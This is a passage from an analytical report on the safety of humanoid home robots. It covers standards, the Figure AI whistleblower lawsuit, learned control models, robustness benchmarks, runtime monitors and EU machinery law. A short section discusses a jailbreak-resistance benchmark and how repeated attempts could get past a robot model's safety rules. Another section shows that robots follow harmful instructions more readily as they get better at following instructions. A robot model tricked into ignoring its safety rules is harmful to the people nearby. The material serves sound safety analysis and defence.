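The maker can still assess the risks under ISO 12100 for an intended use, such as tidying and carrying laundry in a home with adults, children and pets. Even without knowing which home the robot will go to, the maker can foresee misuse such as a child hanging from its arm or someone covering its cameras by dressing it up.

A more serious example is lifting a person. 1X lists NEO's lifting capacity as 154 lb (70 kg), so if the grandmother falls, her family may well ask the robot to pick her up. A task designed for tidying a room doesn't account for how easily lifting could injure a frail person's ribs. The assessment therefore has to cover lifting people, even if only to prevent it.

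For each such case, the maker can remove the danger through design, make the robot recognize the situation and stop, or forbid it in the manual. A ban in the manual is especially weak in a home. An employer can discipline a worker who ignores the manual, but a two-year-old can't read it and a visitor has probably never opened it.

Tests in staff homes help the maker find wrong assumptions, but the sample is small, and it is unusual because the residents work for a robot company and know the machine. Suppose 1X tested in 50 homes and a dangerous arrangement, such as a low window beside the charger, existed in one home in a hundred. Even if the 50 homes were typical, there would be a 60% chance that none of them had it, while about 100 of 10,000 customers' homes would.

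The maker must also decide how reliable the safety functions have to be. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) lists severity, exposure and avoidance as factors, the same three that Brandt applied to falling robots. A home scores badly on exposure because the family is around for hours a day, and on avoidance because a toddler can't be expected to step aside. If severe injury is possible, this points to performance level e. If 10,000 NEOs each ran for four hours a day, the fleet would run for 14.6 million hours a year. A safety function that only just met level d would fail dangerously about 15 times a year across the fleet, and one that only just met level e would do so about one and a half times.

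### ISO 13482 and its revision

The main safety standard for robots in homes is ISO 13482. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), the edition in force, covers three types:

- mobile servant robots, which do jobs such as fetching and carrying;
- physical assistant robots, which support a person's own movements;
- person carrier robots.

NEO would normally be a servant robot, but it comes closer to the second type when it helps someone up from the floor. The edition is meant for users of any age or capability, including children and frail people. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that the edition's hazards include movement, battery charging, wrong autonomous decisions and people who are unaware of the robot. The edition leaves out toys and medical robots.

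The revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, has a wider scope. It covers personal and commercial service robots, which do useful tasks for people outside industrial production. National bodies voted on an earlier draft between August and November 2024. By June 2026 ISO had registered the final draft for formal approval, but by September it had still not published the new edition. A family that receives a NEO this year will therefore get a robot that 1X designed while the old edition was in force and the new one could still be rejected.

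Much of the 124-page 2024 draft is relevant to NEO. Separate clauses deal with instability while the robot travels, while it carries a load and after a collision. Others cover autonomous decisions, mental stress, unauthorized use and the switch between autonomous and manual operation. For most hazards, the draft sets out remedies in the ISO 12100 order, followed by verification and validation.

This draft has the robot do some of the checks that an integrator would make at the site. Its clauses cover sensing objects and the surface underfoot, controlling speed and limiting the space in which the robot operates. This is probably the best available substitute for a visit, since the robot is in the house every day. But its sensors can detect only what their designers anticipated, and the family still has to tell the robot where it may operate.

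### What UL 3300 and an outside certificate can add

A manufacturer can seek outside certification instead of relying on its own tests. UL Solutions, a US testing and certification company, certifies robots to ISO 13482 and to UL 3300, a standard for the United States and Canada. The full title of UL 3300 lists service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. NEO is sold for chores and conversation, so it could fit several of these categories.

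UL Solutions treats interaction between robots and people as a separate concern from mechanical and electrical safety. An outside laboratory could therefore add checks of the product, and it would have less reason than the manufacturer to pass a doubtful result. But it would test a sample robot in a laboratory, so a certificate wouldn't mean that anyone had checked the buyer's home for hazards such as rugs and stairs.

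Buyers would also find it hard to use certificates to choose between robots. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* notes that safety frameworks mainly support conformity assessment, which shows that a product meets the requirements, and don't give criteria for comparing robots. Two certified robots could differ widely in how well they detect a crawling child.

Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* describes a report that calls for more than voluntary certification in Britain. The report argues that existing standards are poorly suited to homes with children, pets and untrained users. It recommends home standards that build on ISO 13482, enforced through national law and certification. It singles out the risks of tripping, entanglement and unintended contact with vulnerable people. These are ordinary household accidents,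 and a laboratory could test for all of them.

### Jae-Seong Lee's argument

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision misses the central problem. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that safety "is not a fixed property of the machine alone" because the robot's movement continuously changes what the resident does, which changes what the robot detects and does next.

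For example, the grandmother sees NEO coming down a narrow hallway and steps to her left. NEO detects her as an obstacle and plans a path to its right, which is the same side, so she turns back and catches her stick on the rug. The robot never touched her and no component failed, so neither a force measurement nor a performance level would show a problem.

Lee then rejects the remedy of restricting the robot to conditions the maker can test, because a household robot that works only in tidy rooms with healthy adults has lost most of its purpose. Homes normally have children, visitors, pets and clutter. Industrial designers can usually set limits on the task, the space and the people, but a home has none of those limits.

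Lee therefore criticises ISO 13482. The standard lists hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong decisions, but he says it has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for the hazards that arise between robot and person. He also asks whose way of walking should count as normal when a committee writes such criteria. Older people are often the intended users of care robots, yet the working groups don't systematically include them.

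The gap is somewhat narrower than this suggests. The 2024 draft has clauses on verifying autonomous decisions and on people's awareness of the robot, and a binding annex on how well safety functions must perform. *Trust and Safety* (2021) lists two ISO technical reports that accompany the 2014 edition, one of them on safety-related test methods. But technical reports are not binding, and a reliable safety function can still carry out a bad decision, so Lee is right that those documents leave the hallway problem largely to the manufacturer.

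He argues his case without injury data, so it's hard to tell how often such encounters would hurt someone. He also demands safety across the full range of human conditions, which no test could prove. But a committee could specify a sample of domestic encounters to test, much as car crash tests sample accidents, and set a maximum rate of contacts and falls. The encounters could include a child-sized dummy that runs out of a doorway, a person with a walking frame who hesitates, and two people who approach from different sides.

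The committee would have little research to draw on for this. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most focus on physical safety. Far fewer address standards or social questions such as trust.

### The case for a light, soft robot

If it works, 1X's approach avoids much of Lee's problem. The Robot Report describes the company's claim that NEO is safe by design. If a robot is too light and soft to injure anyone, nobody needs to predict every encounter or inspect every room. Such a robot also stays safe when its software makes a mistake.

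The only injury figure in NEO's specifications is a head injury criterion below 250. Engineers developed this measure for car crashes. They take the average acceleration of the head, A, in multiples of gravity, over a short interval of T seconds, and calculate

HIC = T × A^2.5

for whichever interval gives the highest result. US frontal crash tests allow 700 for an average-sized male dummy, so 250 is a fairly cautious limit for serious head injury.

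A head impact can score below 250 on the Head Injury Criterion and still be very painful. Over 15 milliseconds, a score of 250 corresponds to an average acceleration of about 49 times gravity. Accelerating a 4.5 kg head that hard takes about 2,200 N, some 17 times the 130 N that ISO/TS 15066 permits on the forehead. NEO may stay far below 250 in normal use, but 1X's list gives neither the test speed nor the part of the robot that struck the head, so the figure could mean a gentle bump or a very painful blow.

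NEO's speed raises the same difficulty. 1X lists a maximum hand speed of 8 m/s. If the hand and the part of the arm that moves with it behave like a 1 kg mass, the contact model for collaborative arms gives a maximum speed of 1.8 m/s for hitting an adult's chest without exceeding the force limit. For the face, the maximum would be 0.26 m/s. At 8 m/s, the force on the chest would peak at about 1,250 N, more than four times the limit.

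Soft padding helps a lot with impacts to the face, which is much stiffer than the chest. If NEO's cover were as soft as a chest, the permitted speed for the face would double to 0.53 m/s. But the cover doesn't extend to whatever the robot is holding. A 2 kg saucepan has a hard rim and triples the moving mass.

Low weight also makes a fall less dangerous, but not harmless. Suppose NEO topples like a rigid pole towards a child 0.8 m tall, standing 1.5 m away. When its head hits hers, the fall has released about 130 J and the robot's head is moving at 5 m/s. The earlier, 65 kg Digit would have released about 300 J. NEO's knees would fold and its body would cushion some of the blow, but a great deal of energy would remain to be absorbed. The stairs in this house would add to the height of the fall.

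NEO isn't especially weak either. It can lift 70 kg, which takes about 690 N, nearly five times the sustained force that ISO/TS 15066 allows on the chest. That lift probably depends on the legs and back, so the arm payload of 8 kg, or about 80 N, is a better guide to how hard an outstretched arm can push. A bent arm can push harder. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes new hands for NEO with touch sensors and force control, which may reduce the danger. These features need working sensors and software, so they are safeguards rather than inherently safe design.

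At its top running speed of 6.2 m/s, the robot has about 580 J of kinetic energy, nearly 20 times as much as at its walking speed. Merritt describes NEO as slow-moving, so 1X presumably keeps it well below these speeds near people. The argument that the design is safe then depends on a software limit, and the family needs to know how reliable that limit is. The argument would be stronger for a robot whose motors could not exceed a safe speed, though that robot would take longer to do chores.

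Lee's point also applies here, because the soft design may change how people behave. In Tech Policy Lab's *Human vulnerability to ‘cuteness’ could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo warns that people form bonds with adorable machines, possibly at the expense of their safety. A child who treats NEO as a friend will spend more time within its reach and may hug its legs while it carries a pan. The friendly appearance may therefore lead to more contacts, even though the robot's lower weight and padding reduce the harm from each one.

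Even so, the light robot is the better choice for a home that nobody will inspect, because it does less damage when the assumptions are wrong. The calculations support choosing a soft 30 kg robot over a hard one of 65 or 129 kg in the same kitchen, but they don't support leaving the soft robot alone with a toddler.

### The Gruendel lawsuit and internal safety review

With no installer at the house, most of the protection comes from the manufacturer's own safety staff. That protection can fail if a company dismisses safety staff for raising concerns, as Robert Gruendel alleges another humanoid maker, Figure AI, did to him. Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued it in a US federal court in California in November 2025.

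According to Gruendel's complaint, impact tests on one of Figure's robots produced forces 20 times the threshold of pain. He estimated that these forces were more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. The complaint also describes a malfunction in which a robot cut a gash about 6 mm deep into a steel refrigerator door. Gruendel says Figure showed prospective investors a safety plan he had prepared, then gutted it after they invested.

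Figure denies the allegations. It said it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and called his claims falsehoods that it would discredit in court. A complaint gives only one side, and the impact figures are hard to interpret without test records showing the speed, the measuring device and the part of the robot that hit it. The case is also not evidence of how 1X treats its safety staff.

The public has no independent test results to show whether Gruendel's account or Figure's is right. If Gruendel's is right, the company had made the relevant measurements, and the dispute was about what to do with them. Under either account, a buyer who read only the product page would have learned nothing about the tests.

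In a factory, more people can object. The integrator has to hand over a risk assessment, the employer can refuse to accept the robot cell, and a worker can call an inspector. These checks sometimes fail, as the deaths in guarded cells show, but a manager at the robot maker can't cancel all of them. With a home robot, a manager who wants to launch on time may be able to overrule the only people who have seen the force measurements.

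A manufacturer could reduce this problem without visiting customers' homes. It could publish its impact and fall tests with the speeds and loads used, give an outside laboratory the authority to block a release, and report injuries in customers' homes to a public body. These steps would not replace a site review, but they would let people outside the company check the assumptions it relies on instead. Which steps the law requires depends on where the robot is sold.

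South Korea is beginning to build an outside check of this kind. *휴머노이드 가이드라인 마련 착수…내년 시범보급 등 확산 대응* (김, 2026) reports that the state's robot industry institute and other bodies have started to draft safety guidelines and test criteria for humanoids, which they plan to refine through trials with real robots. The government will need the criteria soon because it intends to buy and distribute about 1,700 robots next year. *LG전자-로봇산업진흥원, 휴머노이드 안전·품질 표준화 협력* (진, 2026) reports that the same institute has agreed with LG to develop ways to assess safety and usability, and that LG is seeking a pilot safety certificate for its robot CLOiD. The institute isn't a disinterested examiner, since its job is to promote the robot industry, but it doesn't report to LG's product managers.

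## A general-purpose control model: new tasks without a new installation

A family that buys NEO can't know on delivery day everything the robot will do in the house. Redwood, the control model that moves the robot, is a single learned model for many tasks. The family can ask for a new chore at any time, and 1X can replace the model overnight.

In the warehouse cell, the integrator assessed an arm running one known program, and the distance to the light curtain depended on that task. With a control model, a spoken instruction can replace the program, and nobody has to visit the site. A robot in a home can then start a new task when nobody has assessed either the place or the task. Even if the family had paid an expert to check the kitchen for a robot that folds towels, they would need a second visit once the robot started using the air fryer.

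### How a control model produces movement

*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces today's control models to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google took a large model of the kind behind chatbots, which handled both text and images, and trained it to output robot actions directly.

π0.5, which the US company Physical Intelligence released in April 2025, is a well-documented example. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, ran it on wheeled robots with two arms and four cameras. It works in a loop:

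1. The model receives the camera images, the positions of the joints and a request such as "clean the bedroom".
2. It produces a short subtask in words, such as "pick up the pillow".
3. A smaller part of the model starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a plan for the next second. The plan consists of 50 sets of targets for the arms, grippers, base and lift.
4. Simple motor controllers follow the targets, and the model makes a new plan from new images.

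Black and colleagues write steps 2 and 3 as a product of two probabilities:

π(a, s | o, r) = π(a | o, s) × π(s | o, r)

Here o stands for the images and joint positions, r for the request, s for the subtask and a for the movement. The first factor does not include r, so the request can affect the movement only through the subtask. If a parent tells the robot to clear the table but keep away from the baby, the instruction to keep away from the baby can affect the movement only if the subtask includes it.

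An inspector can read a stacking program line by line, but has to run a control model and watch what it does, because the model consists of a vast set of numbers adjusted by training. Two runs from the same starting point can also differ, because each plan starts from random numbers. Black and colleagues' robots had no separate collision detection. That may be acceptable in a supervised experiment, but a product would need some other protection.

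### π0.5 in homes it had not seen

The training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in about 100 homes. These recordings made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other robots, laboratory tasks and web material such as captioned pictures. For the second phase, the team kept robot recordings only if the task succeeded, so the model had few examples of what to do when a chore goes wrong.

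Black and colleagues then tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, in ten trials of each task. They succeeded consistently, though not every time. Unfamiliar drawer handles caused trouble, an arm sometimes hid the spill it was meant to wipe, and one robot kept opening and closing a drawer.

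In another test, the robot had to pick out one named object from five and put it away. Physical Intelligence's summary, *π0.5* (2025), gives success rates of 83% for familiar kinds of object and 94% for unfamiliar ones, but it attributes the 83% to full cleaning tasks. The paper describes both tests as picking out objects. The unfamiliar set was probably easier, since novelty is unlikely to have helped.

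The unfamiliar objects included a pill bottle and two kinds of lighter, and a robot that put one of them in the drawer scored a success. In the house with the two-year-old, it also matters whether she can open that drawer. The scoring for the household chores also did not deduct points for bumping into things. The researchers excluded trials they had cancelled because of robot faults, time limits or other causes. This is reasonable in a study of skill, but someone studying safety would examine the cancelled trials first.

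The team also trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from different numbers of places, ranging from 3 to 104, and tested each version in mock homes. Performance generally improved with more places, and the version with 104 did about as well as one whose training had included the test homes. Without the data from other robots and the web, however, even a version trained in the test homes did much worse.

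This gives buyers good evidence that a robot can be useful in a home its maker has never seen. It is weaker evidence about rare hazards, because the scores are averages over ordinary rooms. A rare hazard can also easily be absent from about 100 training homes, as it can from 1X's staff homes.

### New tasks by spoken instruction

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues describe a successor to π0.5 that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. They gave it open-ended instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, and it followed far more of them than π0.5 did. It succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at many familiar tasks and in 60–80% of attempts at unfamiliar ones.

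Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes how the robot learned to use an air fryer. When someone asked it to load a sweet potato, it made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when someone coached it aloud, one step at a time. After the team trained the planning part of the model on those spoken instructions, the robot could do the job without a coach, and nobody had to record new arm movements.

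The company searched its training data for the source of this ability and found two of its own recordings in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with some material in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much data they can't say for certain which tasks are new to the model. This uncertainty is a problem for a risk assessment under ISO 12100, which begins with the machine's intended use and limits. A manufacturer that can't list everything its robot is able to do has to specify which tasks are allowed and prevent the robot from doing others.

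π0.7 also folded shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, although the company had no recordings of those arms folding laundry. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced human operators, who were also folding shirts with these arms for the first time, managed 80.6%. An integrator used to have to program a task like this, and that was an occasion to assess it.

A robot that follows instructions better is also more likely to carry out bad ones. Ai and colleagues asked robots to put dishes in the trash bin and trash in the dish bin, the reverse of what the training data contained. Earlier models struggled, often because such models repeat what they have seen and ignore the instruction. π0.7 did much better. The earlier models' habit was a crude safeguard against silly requests, and a robot without it needs some other way to refuse a child who tells it to throw away the plates.

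The text instructions to π0.7 include a target duration, which partly determines how fast the robot works. The team set it so that the robot would work faster than in about 85% of the recorded examples. A home robot needs a speed limit that the text cannot override.

Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets other companies upload recordings, train a model for their own robots and run it from the cloud. One customer's robot learned to smooth the edges of metal parts after four days of work with the service. A company that trains its robots this way has probably taken on an integrator's job.

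Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released its latest control model on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable, with gains in dexterity, reliability and safety. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports a 96% success rate in a pilot at Mercedes-Benz, where the robot picked and packed parts. If the robot made 60 picks an hour, a figure invented for illustration, it would fail two or three times an hour. Most failures would probably be misplaced parts, so the 96% measures productivity rather than safety.

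### When the camera, the light or the furniture moves

A robot's surroundings in a home change all day, as the sun goes down or somebody moves a chair. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well control models cope with such changes. They made 10,030 variants of the tasks in LIBERO, an existing set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each variant changes one of seven things: the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the lighting, the background, the image quality, the layout of the objects or the wording of the instruction.

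The ten models tested were fragile. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, succeeded in 94.2% of the original tasks, but its success rate fell to 79.6% with different lighting, 70.4% with a different layout, and 15.8% with the camera moved. Models with an extra camera on the arm's wrist were less affected by darkness and moved cameras, because the close-up view changes less.

Some models barely used the instructions. Without an instruction, the model OpenVLA-OFT's results on one group of tasks hardly changed. When the researchers asked for tomato sauce instead of the original task's alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the models still tended to go for the original object.

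Newer models do much better. *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026), from July, reports an overall score of 89.6% without training on the variants. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 85.7% for π0.5. But a high score on the original tasks doesn't guarantee a high score on the variants. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026), for example, reports 99.0% on the original tasks and 82.5% on the variants. *Leap-VLA* (2026), from November, reports 69.2% overall, with lighting as its weakest point.

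| Success rate (%) | Camera moved | Different starting pose | Different lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, tested by Fei and colleagues | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, tested by Fei and colleagues | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 |
| *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* | 84.8 | 85.5 | 98.4 |
| *MachEmbodied-U0* | 70.2 | 75.7 | 97.6 |
| *Leap-VLA* | 77.2 | 68.4 | 53.5 |

Training can fix much of the weakness once somebody has identified it. In *ZimaBlue* (2026), the score with a moved camera rises from 58.1% to 95.4% after training on the LIBERO-Plus variants. In a different simulation, *VersaCamVLA* (2026) reports that π0.5 lost 16 percentage points when the cameras moved, while a model designed for such changes lost less than one. Neither result covers unanticipated changes.

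These tasks are simulated, and a failed task is usually harmless. The gripper probably closes on air most of the time. But the results matter for the site review. In a factory, the integrator checks the lighting mainly so that people can see the robot and its hazards. When a control model runs the robot, the lighting can also change what the robot does. A camera that someone has knocked sideways still produces a sharp picture, so a self-test for broken components may not detect the problem.

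### A hot pan and a child

Suppose the robot carries a hot pan across the kitchen while the two-year-old plays on the floor. A slow, light brush with the pan could burn her without exceeding any limit on force or pressure. The robot might also put the pan down without hurting her but leave its handle sticking out over the edge, and she could pull it onto herself ten minutes after the robot left the room.

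The danger in both cases comes from what the object is and who is nearby. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report on an earlier Google DeepMind model, uses the term "semantic safety" for following the countless common-sense rules of working around people. In a factory, the integrator deals with such hazards in advance, but a robot that will pick up anything in the kitchen has to apply the rules as it works.

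Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, introduced in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), tests whether a model can recognise such dangers. Its questions present situations in text or pictures, some of them from real injury reports. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the score is the share of cases in which the model's verdict of safe or unsafe matches people's judgement. A second version, ASIMOV-2.0, also includes questions about how severe an injury could be and what would follow from an action.

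The 2025 paper that introduced the benchmark also tests a remedy called a robot constitution, a set of written rules that the model receives along with the situation. Software drafts the rules, looks for cases they handle badly and rewrites them, usually in more general terms. The rules can be specific to one environment, so in principle a family could add one against carrying anything hot through the room where the child is playing, which would serve as a small written site review.

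The latest addition is ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026. A jailbreak is an attempt to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. EconoTimes reports that Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose Google model, resisted 99.5% of jailbreak attempts. But a user can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 39% chance of at least one success.

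ASIMOV's larger limitation is that it tests a model's answers and not the robot's movements, which are the source of danger. A model can classify a hot pan as dangerous and still plan a path that carries it past a child, because a chair hid her from view or because the warning wasn't passed to the part of the system that plans movements. A robot that handles pans needs a good score, but the manufacturer also has to put a dummy child in a test kitchen and measure where the pan goes.

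### A monitor that can override the model

Engineers usually deal with an unpredictable controller by adding a second, much simpler one, an arrangement called runtime assurance. A separate monitor checks the movements the control model generates against a few fixed limits, such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from people. If a movement would break a limit, the monitor slows the robot, stops it or hands control to a simple backup program. Digit 5's separate safety controller appears to follow this approach.

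A laboratory can certify the monitor without understanding the control model. The monitor is small, its rules are explicit, and it can have two channels and regular self-tests like any other safety function. If it works, the robot will keep its distance even if the control model is replaced every week. The monitor must run on the robot, because some customers of Physical Intelligence's cloud service had trouble with their network connections. It must also run all the time, because a safeguard triggered by the control model won't act if the model fails to trigger it.

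The monitor also has to react faster than the control model. π0.7 carries out up to half a second of movement before it switches to a new plan, and its training allows for up to 0.24 s of computing delay. If a child steps into view just after the cameras take a picture, up to 0.74 s could pass before the robot switches to a plan based on images that show her. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 m/s, she would cover about 1.2 m in that time.

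But the monitor can only enforce rules about things it can measure, such as speed and distance. It rarely has information about what an object is or what harm it could cause. A full cup of tea and an empty cup look the same to a distance sensor, and a robot can put a pill bottle in a low drawer, within a child's reach, without exceeding its speed limit. A pan handle left sticking out over the edge of the hob becomes dangerous after the robot has stopped moving.

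Designers can turn some of these dangers into measurements. With a temperature sensor in the gripper, for example, the monitor could keep a hot object at least 2 m from anyone. This works if somebody has foreseen the danger, a reliable sensor for it exists and the kitchen is large enough. In a narrow kitchen, the robot would stop every time someone came in, still holding the hot pan. A better rule might be to put the pan down first, but then the backup program has to find a safe place for it, which again depends on identifying the objects in the kitchen.

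When no usable sensor exists for a danger, the options are to rely on the control model to avoid it or to forbid the task. Forbidding is the better choice for tasks with hot pans or knives until tests of the robot's movements give good evidence that it can do them safely. The robot will do fewer useful chores as a result, which is a reasonable trade-off in a house with a toddler.

### How much experience would be enough

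A manufacturer might answer that its robots have worked for a long time without hurting anyone. How much this proves depends on the number of hours. Suppose failures occur at a constant average rate λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in N hours is

P = e^(−λN)

The highest rate that is still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%. That gives λN = ln 20 ≈ 3, and so

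λ ≈ 3/N

π0.5 was tested on three tasks in three real homes, in about 90 trials of up to five minutes each, or 7.5 hours at most. If nothing dangerous happened in that time, the upper bound would be 0.4 dangerous events per hour. If Digit had no dangerous events in its 65,000 hours, its upper bound would be about 4.6 per 100,000 hours. That is about 46 times the highest rate allowed for performance level d, which is one per million hours.

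The factor of 46 gives a sense of scale, but the two rates measure different things. A performance level covers a single safety function, which can stay broken unnoticed for months if nobody needs it. An accident-free record therefore doesn't prove there were no dangerous failures.

An accident record covers the whole robot and depends on who was nearby. It includes harm that occurs when every component is working, such as a robot carrying hot soup into someone's path. The manufacturer of a home robot needs both an accident record and evidence that the monitor meets level d, because the control model can make unsafe choices even when the monitor meets that level, and a robot with no recorded accidents might still have a monitor that would fail in an emergency.

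The 3/N rule also assumes that the robot and its surroundings stay the same. A new control model changes the robot, so strictly the count of hours should restart from zero. If 10,000 home robots each ran for four hours a day, they would collect 1.2 million hours in a month, enough for a bound of 2.5 in a million per hour. Reaching one in a million in a month would take 25,000 robots, and all of those hours would come from customers' homes.

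### Should an update trigger a new assessment?

Industrial practice suggests that an update to a control model should prompt a new risk review, since even a new program for a fixed arm calls for one. A model update is a bigger change because it can alter how the robot does every task at once. If the model runs in the cloud, the customer may not notice the update. Physical Intelligence presents its ability to update its models rapidly as an advantage.

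A manufacturer should test every update to the control model and release it in stages, however small the change looks, because a retrained model can get worse at a task that nobody meant to change. Before each release, it can rerun the same tests of stops, contact forces, encounters with a dummy child, moved cameras and dim rooms. It can then send the new model to a few hundred homes before the rest, and go back to the old one if something goes wrong. These steps avoid the problems with home visits. Nobody can inspect 10,000 homes every month, and requiring an expensive visit for each update would leave robots running with known defects, since many updates fix faults.

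The site needs a new check when the limits of use change. If an update lets the robot carry hot liquids, climb stairs, lift heavier loads or move faster, the earlier answers about the house no longer cover what it does. The robot should keep the new ability off until the owner has answered questions about the home or an operator has walked the robot through the home. If the monitor changes, the safety functions should be validated again, by an outside body if one certified them. In the European Union, the legal duty depends partly on whether a change counts as a substantial modification.

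A rule that requires a new assessment only after a software update would still not cover the air fryer task, because an owner could coach the robot through it one sentence at a time without changing the software. A new task therefore has to trigger an assessment, as a new software version does, and the robot needs a list of permitted tasks that a spoken request can't extend.

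## The EU Machinery Regulation: a check on the product in place of the site

European law will soon contain something close to a list of permitted tasks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Under its rules for self-evolving machines, whose behaviour can change through learning, the control system must not let the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space".

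The Regulation replaces a directive from 2006 and applies directly in every member state. It covers the design and construction of machines, so most of its duties apply to the manufacturer. A manufacturer has to consider the places where people will use its robot, but doesn't have to visit them.

### What the manufacturer has to assess

The manufacturer assesses risk in much the same steps as in ISO 12100, and must also cover hazards that could foreseeably arise from the machine's intended learning. The recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, add software updates that the manufacturer foresees at the time of sale.

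The manufacturer then compiles a technical file, signs the declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. It must keep the file for ten years. National authorities can ask to see it, including any source code they need to check compliance.

The regulation comes close to requiring a site review for autonomous mobile machines, whose movement has to take account of the risks in the area where they are "intended to move and work". But a manufacturer can probably meet this requirement by assuming a typical warehouse, without knowing about a blind corner in a particular one.

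The instructions have to fill that gap. They must give the conditions in which the machine stays stable, even during foreseeable breakdowns, and the protective measures that users must take. Sales literature may not contradict the instructions on safety. If a humanoid's instructions call for dry floors and a clear view of 4 m at every corner, its seller can't advertise it as ready for any building. This rule could help a lot if authorities enforce it, since buyers mostly learn from advertising that a robot suits unmodified spaces.

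The Regulation also requires a five-year log of safety software versions. Self-evolving machines must also record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. Both records serve only to prove compliance to an authority that asks for them, so an injured worker can't use these provisions to obtain the data.

### Which robots need an outside check

Annex I of the Regulation lists riskier products in two parts. For the six categories in Part A, the manufacturer must always use a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. Part B has 19 categories, including bandsaws, presses and devices that detect people. Their manufacturers may do the assessment alone only if they follow harmonised standards (those the EU has officially listed) that cover all the relevant requirements. For a machine in neither part, the manufacturer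 always does the assessment alone.

Neither part lists robots as a category. A manufacturer can therefore put the CE mark on a 129 kg walking robot without an outside examination, but a portable chainsaw needs one if its design departs from the standards.

This changes when a robot relies on machine learning for its safety. Part A covers self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function. If the system is built into a robot, the notified body assesses only that system and not the rest of the robot. The outcome therefore depends on the design:

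| Design of the robot | Who does the assessment |
|---|---|
| A learned control model moves the robot, and a separate monitor with fixed rules keeps it away from people | The manufacturer alone |
| A neural network detects people and triggers the stop | A notified body for the detection system, if the network counts as self-evolving |
| A learned controller keeps the robot upright, and a fall could hurt someone | Probably a notified body for the balance controller, on the same condition |
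| The robot contains a learned detector that a notified body assessed when it was sold separately | The manufacturer alone |

The first row gives manufacturers an incentive to build a simple monitor, which is good. The last row is less reassuring, because a detector that works well on a steady vehicle may do worse on the head of a walking robot, and no outsider has to check whether it does.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is open to dispute when a manufacturer freezes a network after training so that it no longer learns in use. Intertek (2025), a company that sells certification, argues that such a network is still self-evolving, because it evolved during training and the results of that training appear in operation. The recitals exempt software that cannot learn or evolve and that only executes certain programmed functions. It is unclear whether this exemption covers a frozen network, which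 no longer learns but follows rules it acquired in training, not programmed ones.

The recitals also say that such systems need an outside check because they depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and connect to networks. A frozen detector is just as opaque and dependent on its data as one that keeps learning, so Intertek's reading fits the purpose of the rule, though Intertek also stands to gain business from it. The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" would exclude a frozen detector, and a manufacturer could reasonably rely on that meaning. IBF Solutions, a CE-marking specialist, described the Commission's guide to the Regulation as draft chapters that could still change. For now, two manufacturers with the same detector could reach opposite conclusions about whether it needs an outside check.

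### The rules for autonomous mobile machines

The Regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it performs its essential safety functions without constant operator involvement. Digit and NEO both seem to fit this definition. Such machines must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment shows both are needed.

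European law thus treats the plexiglass around the earlier Digit and the cameras on Digit 5 as alternatives. It leaves the cameras' required detection distance and performance level to standards. Unlike a gap in a barrier, which anyone can see, a gap in a detector's performance takes test data to find.

A person may also supervise the machine from a distance, but may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see its working area directly or by camera. An operator who steers NEO through a chore does more than this, so the operator is probably then a driver and NEO a remote-controlled machine. Such a machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or a regular confirmation signal doesn't arrive in time, which is useful for a robot that depends on a family's internet connection.

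The rules on stability are a poor fit for robots that have to balance. A power failure must not lead to a dangerous situation, and no moving part may fall. If the machine's shape doesn't make it stable enough, the manufacturer must provide a means of anchoring it. Bolting a humanoid to the floor would comply, but the robot could no longer walk around.

Where the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet, the Regulation requires the manufacturer to come as close as possible. The emergency stop also has to work without creating additional risks, which allows a category 1 stop. But the manufacturer first judges whether the robot comes close enough to the requirement, and no outside body has to review that judgement before the sale unless a learned system keeps the robot upright.

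### One humanoid for a factory and a family

Suppose a company sells the same 60 kg humanoid to a car-parts factory and to the family with the two-year-old. The humanoid has Wi-Fi, a learned control model and a neural network that detects people and stops the robot.

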